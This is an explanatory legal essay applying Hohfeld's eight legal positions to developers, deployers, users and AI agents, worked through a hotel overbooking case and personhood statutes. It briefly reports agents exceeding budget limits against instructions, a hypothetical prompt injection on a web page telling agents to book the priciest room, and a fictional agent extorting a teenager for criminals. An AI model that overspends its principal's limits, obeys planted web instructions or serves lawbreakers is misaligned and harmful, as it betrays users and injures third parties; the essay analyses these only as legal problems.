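# Duties and Immunities Among Developers, Deployers, Users and AI Agents

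## What are Hohfeld's eight legal positions?

An AI agent is software, usually a language model connected to tools, that carries out tasks with some independence. It may book a hotel room, compare insurance offers or move money between accounts. At least four parties have a stake in such a task. The developer trained or supplied the model. The deployer built the model into an agent, which it offers or operates. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. A third party is anyone else the agent deals with or harms, such as the hotel or a stranger whose account it emptied by mistake. Courts and legislatures are still working out what these parties owe one another, who can bind whom to a contract, and who is exempt from paying.

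Much of that argument uses a few old words, such as "right", "liability" and "immunity", that each cover several different legal relations. Lawyers and philosophers who want to separate these meanings usually start from a scheme by Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American law professor who taught at Stanford and then Yale. He set it out in two *Yale Law Journal* articles, in 1913 and 1917, and died before he finished revising them. Most later readers know the articles from the book that combined them, *Fundamental Legal Conceptions As Applied in Judicial Reasoning*.

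In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) blamed a good deal of bad legal reasoning on the assumption that every legal relation can be reduced to "rights" and "duties". Judges used "right" to mean four different things and switched between them without noticing. He called such words "chameleon-hued" and considered them a danger to clear thought.

People still use the word "right" for different legal positions. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) gives an example from Hungary, where citizens have a "right to know" the assets of both members of parliament and local representatives. Members of parliament must submit their declarations for publication whatever anyone does, so citizens can simply expect publication. A local representative has to submit one only once a citizen inquires. The citizen can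 therefore create the duty by inquiring, and one who never inquires has no grounds for complaint.

### The four pairs

Hohfeld thought formal definitions of these basic relations were useless, and explained them through tables and cases. Later writers have offered formal definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), revised in 2025, defines each position with an "if and only if", and reports that scholars widely accept the analysis but disagree about its details.

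A has a **claim** that B do something if and only if B has a **duty** to A to do it. In Hohfeld's usual example, if X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off. The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from each party's side. Hohfeld used "right" in a strict sense for this position, but he suggested "claim" as the best synonym, and it avoids the ambiguity of "right".

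A has a **privilege** to do something when A has no duty not to do it. B then has a **no-claim**, meaning that B cannot demand that A refrain. A privilege does not protect A from interference. That protection would be a claim, which has to be established separately. Hohfeld illustrated this with an example adapted from the jurist John Chipman Gray, in which the owners of a shrimp salad tell a diner to eat it if he can, but do not agree to leave him alone. The diner wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and nobody wrongs him if one of the owners holds the dish so tightly that he cannot get at it.

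The other two pairs concern changes to claims, duties and privileges. A has a **power** when A can change B's legal position by A's own act, and B's exposure to that change is a **Hohfeldian liability**. For example, if a landowner mails someone an offer to sell a piece of land for $10,000, the recipient can put both of them under contract by mailing an acceptance, from the moment the letter arrives. If the land is worth $15,000, Hohfeld put the value of the recipient's power at about $5,000. He analysed agency in the same terms. A principal gives a legal agent (the person who acts for another under that other's control) powers to alter the principal's legal position, for instance by making contracts that bind the principal.

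A person can have a legal power without having permission to use it. A landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z can still pass good title to Z, but breaches a duty to Y by doing so. *Legal Rights* (Herstein, 2023) mentions the starker case of a thief under the old market overt rule, who seemingly had the legal power to sell stolen goods but obviously had no privilege to do so.

The definition of a power is less settled. For Hohfeld, a person has a power whenever a change in legal relations is under their volitional control, which Herstein notes seems too broad. A person who deliberately damages a neighbour's car acquires a duty to pay for the damage, yet hardly anyone would call this exercising a legal power. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's narrower account, an act exercises a power only if the law attaches the change to it because people can reasonably be expected to do that act only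 to bring about the change. This account counts signing a contract as exercising a power, but not damaging the car.

Finally, B has an **immunity** when A lacks the power to change B's position, and A's lack of power is a **disability**. A landowner has an immunity against nearly everyone, since a passer-by cannot sell the land. But the owner has a Hohfeldian liability toward a sheriff who has a valid court order to sell it.

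The table shows both of Hohfeld's arrangements, with examples from the encyclopedia. A position's correlative is the one the other party holds in the same relation, and its opposite is the one the same person cannot hold at the same time.

| If A has a… | B has a… (correlative) | A does not have a… (opposite) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | duty | no-claim | An employee has a claim to wages, and the employer has a duty to pay them. |
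| privilege | no-claim | duty to do the contrary | A walker may pick up a shell on the beach; others have no claim that the walker leave it. |
| power | Hohfeldian liability | disability | A ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, and the midshipman has a new duty. |
| immunity | disability | Hohfeldian liability | The US Congress cannot impose on citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross. |

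### Two parties and one act

Each of these relations joins exactly two parties and concerns one specified act. Schlag (2015), in *How to Do Things with Hohfeld*, therefore says that the analysis has to start again if either party or the act changes. For example, A's claim that B stay off some land doesn't settle whether A may walk on it, because A's walking is a different act. The parties need not be human. Sichelman (2025), in *The Order of Physical Law*, which applies Hohfeld's scheme to quantum measurement, lists corporations, partnerships and the state among the possible actors. Developers and deployers can therefore be either party to a relation, but whether software can be a party is a separate question.

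A simple notation keeps the parties and the act in view. The holder of the position comes first and the other party second:

- Claim(x, y, act) is equivalent to Duty(y, x, act). The act is y's, and y owes it to x.
- Privilege(x, y, act) means that x owes y no duty not to act. It is equivalent to No-claim(y, x, not acting).
- Power(x, y, relation) means that x can change that legal relation of y's. It is equivalent to Hohfeldian-liability(y, x, relation).
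- Immunity(y, x, relation) means that x lacks the power to change that relation. It is equivalent to Disability(x, y, relation).

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, write a claim and its corresponding duty as the same formula. They also note an asymmetry in Hohfeld's table of opposites. A no-claim is the negation of a claim with the same content, but a privilege to do something is the negation of a duty *not* to do it. Hohfeld had seen this himself. Someone who contracts to walk on his own land has both a privilege and a duty to walk there, and the two are consistent because the privilege excludes a duty to keep off. The asymmetry causes no problems as long as the act is written out each time.

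For example, Claim(owner, walker, stay off) holds at the start, and with it Duty(walker, owner, stay off). The owner also has a power over that relation, and uses it by telling the walker to come in. This replaces the claim with Privilege(walker, owner, enter). It does not create Claim(walker, owner, leave the gate unlocked), which would require a promise from the owner or a rule of law. A neighbour had no power to give the permission, so Immunity(owner, neighbour, the walker's duty to stay off) held throughout.

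Hohfeld's 1917 article also covers property rights, which hold against the whole world. Sreenivasan (2024), in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, reconstructs Hohfeld's view that an owner's apparently single right against everybody is a large collection of similar but separate claims, each against one person who bears one duty. Hohfeld called such claims "multital". Because the claims are separate, an owner can let two friends onto the land and keep the claims against everyone else, and one person can trespass without putting anyone else in breach. Similarly, if a developer and a deployer each owe the user a duty of care, those are two duties, and one company can breach its duty while the other fulfils its own.

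The legal philosopher James Penner objects that this makes duties impossibly hard to know, since I would have to learn who owns each thing around me before I could tell what I owe. Sreenivasan's reply includes the example of a man carrying an anvil across a bridge. The man sees people below and knows he has a duty to each of them not to drop it, though he has no idea who they are. For readers who are not satisfied by this, Sreenivasan adds a rule of inference that if an owner's property claim holds against one person, a matching claim holds against any other person. It seems common sense that a duty can be owed to a particular person whom nobody could have named beforehand.

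### "Liability" and "immunity" outside the scheme

In ordinary legal English, liability means having to pay damages or bear a penalty. A Hohfeldian liability is only exposure to another's power, so the adjective "Hohfeldian" is worth keeping. Hohfeld's example was a Virginia statute under which men between certain ages were "liable to serve as jurors". These men had what he called "a liability to have a duty created", and the duty to sit on a jury arose only when the litigants and court officers took the necessary steps. A Hohfeldian liability can also be welcome, as when another person has the power to make someone a gift.

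Hohfeld used the same distinction against writers who held that an innkeeper has a standing duty to serve every member of the public. He argued that the innkeeper has a duty to serve a traveller only once that traveller makes a proper application and tenders the price. Each traveller has a power to impose the duty in this way, and the innkeeper can end all these powers by going out of business.

This reasoning also helps with a doubt about whether every claim has a matching duty. Herstein reports an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick in which a statute gives a dead person's children a right to a share of the estate, enforceable against the executor, before a court has appointed one. No one yet seems to have the matching duty. A defender of Hohfeld can answer that the children have something short of a claim until the appointment, much as the man on the jury list has something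 short of a duty. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer is good enough.

"Immunity" misleads in a different way, because many protections called immunities are hard to classify in Hohfeld's terms. A tax exemption is an immunity in his sense, since the state lacks the power to impose the duty to pay. But authorities differ on the protection against self-incrimination. Hohfeld classed it as a privilege, because the witness has no duty to testify, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a witness's right not to be *ordered* to incriminate himself as an immunity. Both can be correct, since the privilege concerns the witness's duty and the immunity concerns the court's power to create it.

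The difference matters most for a liability shield, meaning any rule that spares a party from being sued or from paying. Such a rule may remove the duty, so that the party did nothing wrong, or it may leave the duty in place and take away the injured person's power to get damages for the breach. Schlag points out that a duty can exist without any available remedy, and that the remedy needs its own analysis. Hohfeld's article gives the example of *Skelton v. Skelton* (1677), a case about tenants who committed "waste", or lasting damage to the land. Lord Chancellor Finch distinguished a tenant who had a right in the trees from one who was only exempt from being sued at law, and held that the second should still face an injunction to stop the damage. Anyone reading the word "immunity" in a statute about AI would need to ask whether it removes the duty or only exempts the company from suit before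 concluding that the company was free to do as it liked.

### The objection that the scheme only describes

Hohfeld's categories do not show who holds a given legal position or who ought to hold it. Arthur Corbin, a colleague of Hohfeld's and an early enthusiast for his work, warned in 1921 that being able to define rights, duties and powers does not establish whether they exist in a given case. To decide that, he said, judges must look to policy, custom or the community's sense of justice. A critic may fairly question how useful the categories are, since a court could not decide from a table of correlatives whether a deployer should compensate a stranger.

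Schlag accepts the point as a description of the method, which concerns "how to think, not what to think". According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the scholar Newman offers a similar defence. Newman argues that Hohfeld never set out to explain why certain rights belong together, so dividing property into many small relations does not imply that the collection is arbitrary.

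The better defence needs no theory of justice and rests on Hohfeld's analysis of actual judgments. In *Quinn v. Leathem*, an Irish case that reached the House of Lords, Lord Lindley began from a man's liberty to earn his living by dealing with anyone willing to deal with him. He called that liberty a right and said its correlative was a general duty not to obstruct it. Hohfeld replied that the duty does not follow, because the liberty is a privilege, and a privilege entails only that other people have no claim that the man refrain from dealing. Perhaps they should also have a duty not to interfere, but that is "ultimately a question of justice and policy", and Lindley had answered it by changing the meaning of "right".

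The same check works on a proposal that nobody has yet litigated, such as a hypothetical bill that gives users "the right to stop an AI agent". That right might be a privilege, so that a user who shuts the agent down midway breaks no duty to the deployer. It might be a claim, so that the deployer must supply a working off switch. It might be a power, so that the user's instruction to stop ends the agent's authority to make contracts in the user's name. Or it might be an immunity, so that the deployer cannot remove the user's privilege, claim or power by rewriting its terms of service. Only the claim would, by itself, give the user grounds to sue a deployer that supplied no off switch.

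## What legal relations arise when an AI agent makes one booking?

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book three nights in a hotel at no more than $300 a night, and the agent books a non-refundable room at $540 a night. The bill is $1,620, which is $720 more than the $900 the user allowed. One company trained the model, and another built the agent around it and sells the agent by subscription. The hotel took the booking through its website and did not know about the user's limit.

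Agents have made errors of this kind in experiments. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over the prices of real products, with one model buying and the other selling. Some buyer agents completed purchases above their budget despite instructions to reject such deals. Some seller agents accepted less than the wholesale cost, so a hotel that uses an agent could also lose money. The nine models in the study are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the legal problem arises even if an agent overpays for only one room.

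### Six pairs or ten

Each Hohfeldian relation joins two parties, so the analysis starts by listing the pairs. The developer, deployer, user and hotel form six pairs: developer–deployer, developer–user, developer–hotel, deployer–user, deployer–hotel and user–hotel. If the software can hold legal positions of its own, it also forms a pair with each of these four parties, for a total of ten. In general, *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If a separate company hosts the model and a booking platform passes the order to the hotel, there are six persons and 15 pairs, or 21 pairs with the software.

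If one company both trains the model and sells the agent, the number falls to three persons and three pairs. The same happens if the hotel offers the agent itself, but then the user's position changes too. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law and AI, describes a customer who tells an airline's own AI agent to book a flight for under $300. That customer is at best a third party, because the software acts for the airline. The paper contrasts this with an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers, where the author's agency relationship would be with the company. In the hotel example, an independent company sells the agent, so one can at least argue that somebody was acting for the user.

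Under present law, the four pairs that include the software appear to have no legal relations. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents at common law. One reason is the American definition of agency, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes. It requires one person to show assent to another acting on their behalf and under their control, and the other to agree to do so. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that software does not agree to anything in this sense.

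The software's conduct still matters because a duty can be about it. In Sichelman's formal version of Hohfeld's scheme, a duty between two parties can concern something other than their own acts, such as a state of affairs. So Duty(deployer, user, the agent's booking costs no more than $900) is a valid Hohfeldian duty between the deployer and the user, and the software is not a party to it.

### The booking, stage by stage

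The table lists the main positions. "Settled" means ordinary contract law, applied to the terms, gives an answer. "Disputed" means lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the position exists or who holds it. "Empty" means one of the two parties cannot hold a position, or nothing has happened yet to create one.

| Stage | Pair | Position in question | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | user, deployer | The deployer's claim to the subscription fee; the user's claim to the promised service | Settled |
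| Sign-up | user, deployer | The deployer's power to change the terms later, or the user's immunity from such changes | Disputed |
| Sign-up | developer, deployer | Claims under their contract for the model | Settled |
| Sign-up | developer, user | The user's claim to a model that keeps to spending limits | Disputed |
| Instruction | user, deployer | The user's power to put the deployer under a duty by naming a ceiling | Disputed |
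| Instruction | user, hotel | Any claim concerning a room | Empty, since the agent has not chosen a hotel |
| Booking | user, hotel | The hotel's claim to $1,620 from the user | Disputed |
| Booking | deployer, hotel | The hotel's claim against the deployer if the user need not pay | Disputed |
| Booking | developer, hotel | The hotel's claim that the developer take care to prevent unauthorised bookings | Disputed |
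| Discovery | user, hotel | The user's power to cancel and claim to a refund | Settled by the terms of the rate, if there is a contract |
| Discovery | user, deployer | The user's claim to $720; any immunity the deployer has under its terms | Disputed |
| Discovery | developer, user | The user's claim to $720 | Disputed |
| Discovery | developer, deployer | The deployer's claim to reimbursement for what it pays the user | Settled where their contract covers it |
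| All stages | software and each of the others | Any position | Empty |

The words "no more than $300 a night" may limit the power to bind the user, in which case a booking at $540 a night gives the hotel no claim against the user. Or they may leave that power intact and only create a duty not to exceed the limit, much as a landowner who has promised not to sell to Z can still pass good title to Z. The user would then owe the hotel $1,620 and would have to seek the excess $720 from somebody else. Lawyers who agree that the booking binds the user may still disagree about whose power was exercised. The user may have exercised their own power, using the agent as a tool, or the deployer may have exercised a power on the user's behalf.

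"Non-refundable" normally means that a guest who cancels has no claim to the money back. The guest may still have a power to cancel, and using it ends the hotel's duty to keep the room. A user who cancels without checking the terms lets the hotel sell the room again and may get nothing in return.

The entries are deliberately narrow. People usually state rights broadly and duties narrowly, so the two can seem not to match. Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, discusses Raz's example of a single right to personal security that is the basis for separate duties not to assault or imprison someone. Following the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, Jonker answers that a claim and a duty correspond only when both are stated at the same level of generality. A user's claim to good service matches an equally vague duty to provide it, and neither settles whether a $540 room was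 a breach, whereas a claim that the booking stay under $900 does.

### Several companies shape one agent

Booking through a human travel agent involves fewer legal relations than booking through an AI agent. The traveller is the principal, the travel agent is the legal agent, and the hotel is the third party. As Cheong, Hua and colleagues acknowledge in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, the travel agent may have employees or pass work to another firm, but the law treats each link as one principal and one agent. If the travel agent books a room that is too expensive, it is fairly clear who made that decision.

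The later version of *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that AI agents do not have this structure. The trainer sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. A host decides how the model runs on its servers. The deployer writes the surrounding software and standing instructions, other companies supply tools such as a price search, and the user then adds a request. Cheong and colleagues conclude that none of these parties fits the role of legal agent on its own, and that the user has no contract with most of them. The user also cannot see or change most of what steers the agent.

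The agent could have booked the $540 room for several reasons. The model may have stopped applying the price ceiling during a long task, or a search tool may have returned prices for the wrong dates. The deployer may have told the agent to prefer partner hotels, which would raise a question of divided loyalty. Someone may even have planted an instruction on a web page for visiting agents to pick the most expensive room, since a model processes web pages and the user's request in the same way. Cheong and colleagues note that without internal logs or the companies' instructions to the model, an outsider can hardly tell careless testing from a risk that a company knowingly took.

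Others also accept that several companies are involved, but conclude that an AI agent can have multiple principals. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Lior thinks these can include the developer and the deployer, and that they can be jointly liable. Anyone applying agency law may eventually have to choose between these views, but Hohfeld's scheme doesn't require the choice. It replaces the question of who the principal is with narrower ones, such as who owed the user a duty to keep the price under the ceiling and who had the power to bind the user to the hotel. The answers may be two different companies, and neither depends on calling anyone a principal.

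Control over the software is also distinct from a legal power. A developer can change how an agent behaves overnight by updating the model. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) emphasises that the relationship between developer and user continues for as long as the user relies on the AI, since the developer chose every feature and may revise it. An update that makes the agent worse at keeping to budgets may breach a duty the developer already owes the user, if there is one, but it does not by itself change anyone's claims or duties. By contrast, a company that rewrites its terms of service is trying to exercise a Hohfeldian power, which it may not have.

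### What a broken duty creates

The table lists the user's claim to $720 as a single position, but a contract could give the user several different positions after a breach. Logicians use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that applies because someone has failed in another duty, such as the duty to pay a late fee on unpaid rent. In *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, Dong, van der Torre and Yu extend the idea from duties to all four of Hohfeld's pairs. In their opening example, a lease requires the tenant to pay on the first of the month, and the tenant has still not paid by the fifth.

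Assume, for the sake of the example, that the deployer owed the user a duty to keep the booking under $900. The definitions then apply as follows:

- A contrary-to-duty claim arises automatically when the duty goes unfulfilled and no exception applies. In the lease, the landlord at once has a claim to the late fee. In the booking, a clause promising to refund any overspending would give the user a claim to $720 as soon as the deployer's agent books the room.
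- A contrary-to-duty power is a power to recognise the failure as a violation. The claim arises only if the holder uses it. The deployer's terms might provide a refund only if the user reports the error, so that a user who never reports it has no claim to the money.
- A contrary-to-duty privilege frees the injured party from a duty of their own. A tenant without heating may withhold rent, and a user might likewise be free to withhold the next subscription fee.
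- A contrary-to-duty immunity protects the party that failed to perform when there is a recognised exception, by disabling the other side's power to recognise a violation. The terms might make an exception for cases where the hotel's website displayed the wrong price.

In the paper, these are conditional positions, with a slash meaning "given that". The automatic version is Claim(user, deployer, pay $720 / ceiling exceeded), and the version that requires a report is Power(user, deployer, the claim to $720 / ceiling exceeded).

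The difference matters most to a user who doesn't notice the charge. The deployer already owes that user $720 under the automatic clause, but owes nothing under the reporting clause until the user reports the charge. Sichelman's distinction between contingent duties and powers helps explain why. A contingent duty depends on a future event and can be known in advance, so the event changes the facts but not the rule. The automatic clause has been in force since sign-up, and the overspending only triggered it. A user who reports the charge exercises a power, because the report changes the deployer's legal position.

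Dong and colleagues add another option, which they call revision of duty. The landlord and tenant can agree to move the rent date to the tenth, so that non-payment on the first no longer counts as a violation. Similarly, the user might learn that every cheaper hotel near a conference was full, and agree with the deployer to raise the ceiling to $540. In their model, recognising a violation rules out revising the duty in that case, and vice versa, so a user who has agreed to the new ceiling can no longer treat the booking as a breach. The user can also wait, which leaves both options open.

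A contract can allow one party to revise a duty alone, so a user has reason to read the terms. If the deployer may raise the ceiling afterwards without the user's agreement, the user's claim to $720 is worth very little. The contract should also state whether a remedy replaces the original duty or adds to it. The deployer owes nothing more after paying $720 if the remedy replaces the duty, but might still have to find a room for $900 if the remedy adds to it.

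None of this changes the hotel's position. The deployer broke its duty, so the new claims and powers hold between the deployer and the user. They might include a power to cancel the subscription. A power to cancel the room and recover the money would have to come from the hotel's terms or from a rule of law that applies between the user and the hotel.

A power to recognise a breach also requires somebody to receive the complaint. Dong and colleagues imagine AI agents that represent each party and choose whether to recognise, revise or wait. If the deployer's software handled both the booking and the complaint, it might reject the report. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, argue that anyone who automates such a function has to explain how a challenge can reach a party who can revise the decision. This seems a sensible test for a refund clause.

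The model starts from a signed agreement, so it suits the relationship between the user and the deployer, who have a contract. It is less useful between the user and the developer, who may have no contract and therefore no terms setting out a remedy. The paper also leaves the model's formal semantics to later work.

### Joint causes and duties without a claimant

Suppose the model loses track of a spending limit in one long task out of a thousand, and the deployer has left out the price check that would have caught the error. The $720 loss would not have happened without both failures. Analyzing two parties at a time seems badly suited to a loss that the developer and deployer caused together.

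Hohfeld rejected the idea that several people can share one duty. In a passage that Sreenivasan quotes, he objected that if B, C and D shared a single duty, C and D would be under a duty that *B* stay off the land. By the same reasoning, the developer and the deployer have duties with different content. The developer might owe the user a reasonably reliable model, and the deployer a price check before payment. A company can still take on responsibility for another's work, but somebody has to establish that further duty. For example, a deployer that guarantees its users against model errors owes them $720 whichever company was at fault.

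This reply explains the duties better than the money. If both companies are liable for the whole loss, the user has a claim to $720 against each of them but should not receive $1,440. Another rule must end the claim against one company when the other pays, and perhaps let the company that paid recover a share. Each claim is between two parties, but the rule that connects the claims is not part of any single two-party relation.

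*Scaling Up Legal Relations* makes a more general objection of this kind, that Hohfeld's scheme is incomplete because complex legal relations interact as a system and are more than collections of simple ones. Sichelman and Smith (2024), in *A Network Model of Legal Relations*, recover some of this structure by modelling property relations between individuals as a network and measuring how far it divides into communities. Their model is deliberately simple and static, so a similar map of the booking could show who has claims against whom, but not how one payment cancels a second debt. The objection seems correct as far as it goes, and the practical answer is to keep Hohfeld's pairs and write down the rules that connect them.

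Another doubt is whether anyone can owe a duty to people who cannot yet be identified. When the user signs up, no one knows which hotel the agent will choose, so any duty the deployer has to hotels seems to be owed to nobody. Jonker answers that someone can owe a duty to "whoever" fits a description. If a person sets a trap on a country's border, where the law gives no rights to anyone still outside, the trap-setter has a duty not to injure whoever crosses, and whoever crosses has the matching claim. On a rival account, the duty arises only when somebody crosses. Jonker finds it odd to say that the trap-setter has no duty before then, but concedes that the two accounts may differ only in notation. On both accounts, the hotel has its claim by the time of the booking. They differ over whether a deployer that releases a careless agent has breached a duty before the agent books anything.

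Public duties are harder to fit into Hohfeld's scheme, which pairs duties with claims. Suppose a statute requires deployers to keep a record of every purchase their agents make, and this deployer deletes its records. It has broken the law, but perhaps it owed the duty to no one. Jonker's best reply is that Hohfeld's pairing covers only directed duties, meaning duties owed to someone. Raz suggested that people have a duty to respect art, though art has no rights. If nobody is owed that duty, it is not a counterexample to Hohfeld, and Jonker allows that duties of public law may work the same way. One could also treat the state as the claim-holder, since it can be a party to Hohfeldian relations. But Boer and Sileno observe that the authority that enforces a duty may neither hold the corresponding right nor bear the duty.

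Enforcement again involves two-party relations. A regulator may have the power to fine the deployer, and the deployer then has a Hohfeldian liability to the regulator. That power does not give the user a claim. The missing records might help the user prove what went wrong, but the user could not recover the $720 just by showing that the deployer had deleted them, unless the statute or a court had also made deployers owe the duty to their users.

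## Can an AI agent itself hold a duty, a power or an immunity?

Under current American law, an AI agent cannot hold a duty, a power or an immunity. Legal relations hold between persons, a category that includes companies and governments but not software. Judges could in principle change this, since American courts make some law by deciding cases. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed statutes to prevent this. Lawmakers have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022.

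The statutes differ in wording. Idaho's, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's code. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee's law does the same for AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and defined legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person.

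A new definition of "person" only affects laws that use that word, so North Dakota could still pass a statute that puts a duty on "an AI agent". An earlier draft before the North Dakota Legislative Assembly would also have denied AI "any right personhood entails", but that phrase would not have ruled out duties either. Utah's definition is less clear. It could mean that AI cannot hold the full set of rights and obligations, or that it cannot hold any of them.

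Under Utah's law, the state's courts can no longer recognise an AI as a person, which in Hohfeld's terms is a disability. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, challenges the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

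Some pending bills deal with legal positions one at a time. Ohio's would bar AI systems from marrying, leading a business, owning property or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Missouri's would treat AI systems as incapable of being at fault or liable, and would give no effect to attempts to put all the blame on one, according to a summary from the state's House of Representatives. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and the sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A Kentucky representative had the same worry about criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

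### One question becomes eight

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) argues that a common definition of a legal person, anything with rights and duties of its own, is too broad. If a legislature worried that household robots feel pain and passed a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them, the robots would have a right under one leading theory of rights. Yet people could still own them and switch them off. Animals have similar protections today, and slaves once had them, without being legal persons.

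Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of parts, including basic protections, owning property, not being anyone's property, making contracts and bearing duties. A legislature can grant some of these without the rest. Combined with Hohfeld's scheme, this splits the question of whether an AI agent is a person into eight smaller questions. The table applies them to the hotel booking with the $900 ceiling.

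| If the software had a… | …then in the booking | Other party's position |
|---|---|---|
| claim | The hotel would owe a refund to an account in the software's own name. | Hotel: duty |
| duty | The software would have to keep the price under the ceiling. | User: claim |
| privilege | The software could refuse the user's order to give a false name. | User: no-claim |
| no-claim | The software could not object when the user switches it off. | User: privilege |
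| power | The software could put the hotel under a duty to keep a room by accepting its offer. | Hotel: Hohfeldian liability |
| Hohfeldian liability | The user could give the software a new duty by lowering the ceiling. | User: power |
| immunity | The deployer could not cancel the software's contract with the hotel. | Deployer: disability |
| disability | The software could not commit the user to more than $900. | User: immunity |

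Kurki sets different conditions for different parts of the bundle. Claims normally belong only to beings of "ultimate value", those that matter for their own sake. An AI need only be able to perform in the relevant legal setting to hold duties and powers. For example, it can make a contract if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing, whether or not it has any inner experience of what a contract is.

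*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) separates legal personhood, the status of holding rights or duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn baby has legal personhood but hardly any legal agency. An AI agent is in nearly the reverse position, since it already has much of the practical ability but no legal personhood, which may be why the most developed proposal begins with duties.

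### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that the law treat highly capable AI agents as "legal actors". An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes actions to the entity itself and imposes duties on it, even if it has no rights. The article notes that the law already separates rights from duties when it protects young children, comatose patients and future generations without giving them an adult's duties. To justify imposing duties without rights, the article gives the example of a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade. It argues that requiring the knife to do so would seem perfectly reasonable.

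The proposal targets what the article calls AI henchmen, agents that serve their principals loyally and break the law whenever doing so benefits the principal. Agency law relies on human employees having an independent duty to obey the law, even when they are ordered to break it, but software that replaces them has no such duty. The authors worry most about government work, where immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from being sued afterwards.

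In one of the article's fictional examples, criminals instruct an AI agent to extort cryptocurrency, and it threatens a 16-year-old called Kendall with fake pornographic images until he hands over $90,000. If the software has a duty not to threaten him, Kendall has the correlative claim against the software, but that claim gets him nothing because the criminals have the money. So the article also proposes requiring the people who develop, deploy or use AI agents to ensure that their agents follow the law. Courts could penalise these people after an agent breaks the law, and in government and other high-stakes settings, developers, deployers or users might have to show that an agent is law-following before they deploy it.

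Many legal duties also depend on a mental state such as intent or knowledge. According to the article, courts could infer one from outward evidence, as they do with people. Information someone entered into the model could count as known to it, and the model's written reasoning could be evidence of its intent. Legislatures could also define a separate offence for AI agents without the mental element, such as the article's "deceptive business practice*", where the asterisk distinguishes it from the human crime.

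One objection to AI agents holding duties is that duties on people could be enough, such as the deployer's duty to keep the booking under $900. O'Keefe (2025) considers a version of this objection in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. Under what he calls the Fictive Approach, an AI agent "violates" a law if a human who did the same thing would have violated it. He compares this to calling a king's acts unlawful although nobody can prosecute him. The approach is easy to adopt because it requires no new legal category.

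O'Keefe still prefers actual duties in some cases. His strongest reason is that agents may soon do things no human can do, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or delegating work to copies of themselves, and a jury could hardly judge how the law would treat a human who did that. He adds that a law written only for AI agents has no human version to compare it with. Finally, *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that holds an employer liable for an employee's tort, applies only if the employee committed a tort, which an agent without duties cannot do.

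The first reason is good, but it shows only that courts need rules written for software. The other two are weaker, because a legislature can write an AI-specific rule as a duty on deployers to ensure that their agents behave in a certain way. It can also tell courts to apply *respondeat superior* as if the software had committed a tort, an option O'Keefe mentions but considers less economical. Giving AI agents actual duties would probably make the law tidier, but Kendall would still have to recover his money from a person or a company.

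### What could a claimant collect?

A user who wins a judgment against a party without assets recovers no money. Kurki notes that fines and compensation only make sense if the AI can own property. A court could instead order somebody to disable the AI, and that threat might deter even an AI with no self-interest, since a disabled AI cannot pursue its goals. But disabling the booking agent would not return the user's $720. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) quotes Hadfield and Koh, who conclude that AI agents that can be sued in their own name would need assets that a court could seize.

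In Roman law, a slave owner could grant a slave a *peculium*, a fund with which the slave traded and made contracts. The owner owned whatever the slave acquired and was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund. Brensing proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a system works through an operating company with a limited purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The operating company could owe the duties and own the assets because companies are already legal persons.

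How much the user recovers then depends on how much is in the fund. If the deployer's operating company holds $500 and owes the user $720, the user loses $220 unless someone else has to make up the difference. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) calls this danger *responsibility laundering* and reports an argument by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that humans could use AI persons to shield themselves. Brensing proposes making the holding company ultimately liable. This protects the user, but in the same way ordinary liability would, by providing a solvent company to sue.

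The argument for suing the software is stronger when nobody can find its owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares an AI agent that outlives its creator to a ship. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself and have the authorities arrest it without first finding its owner.

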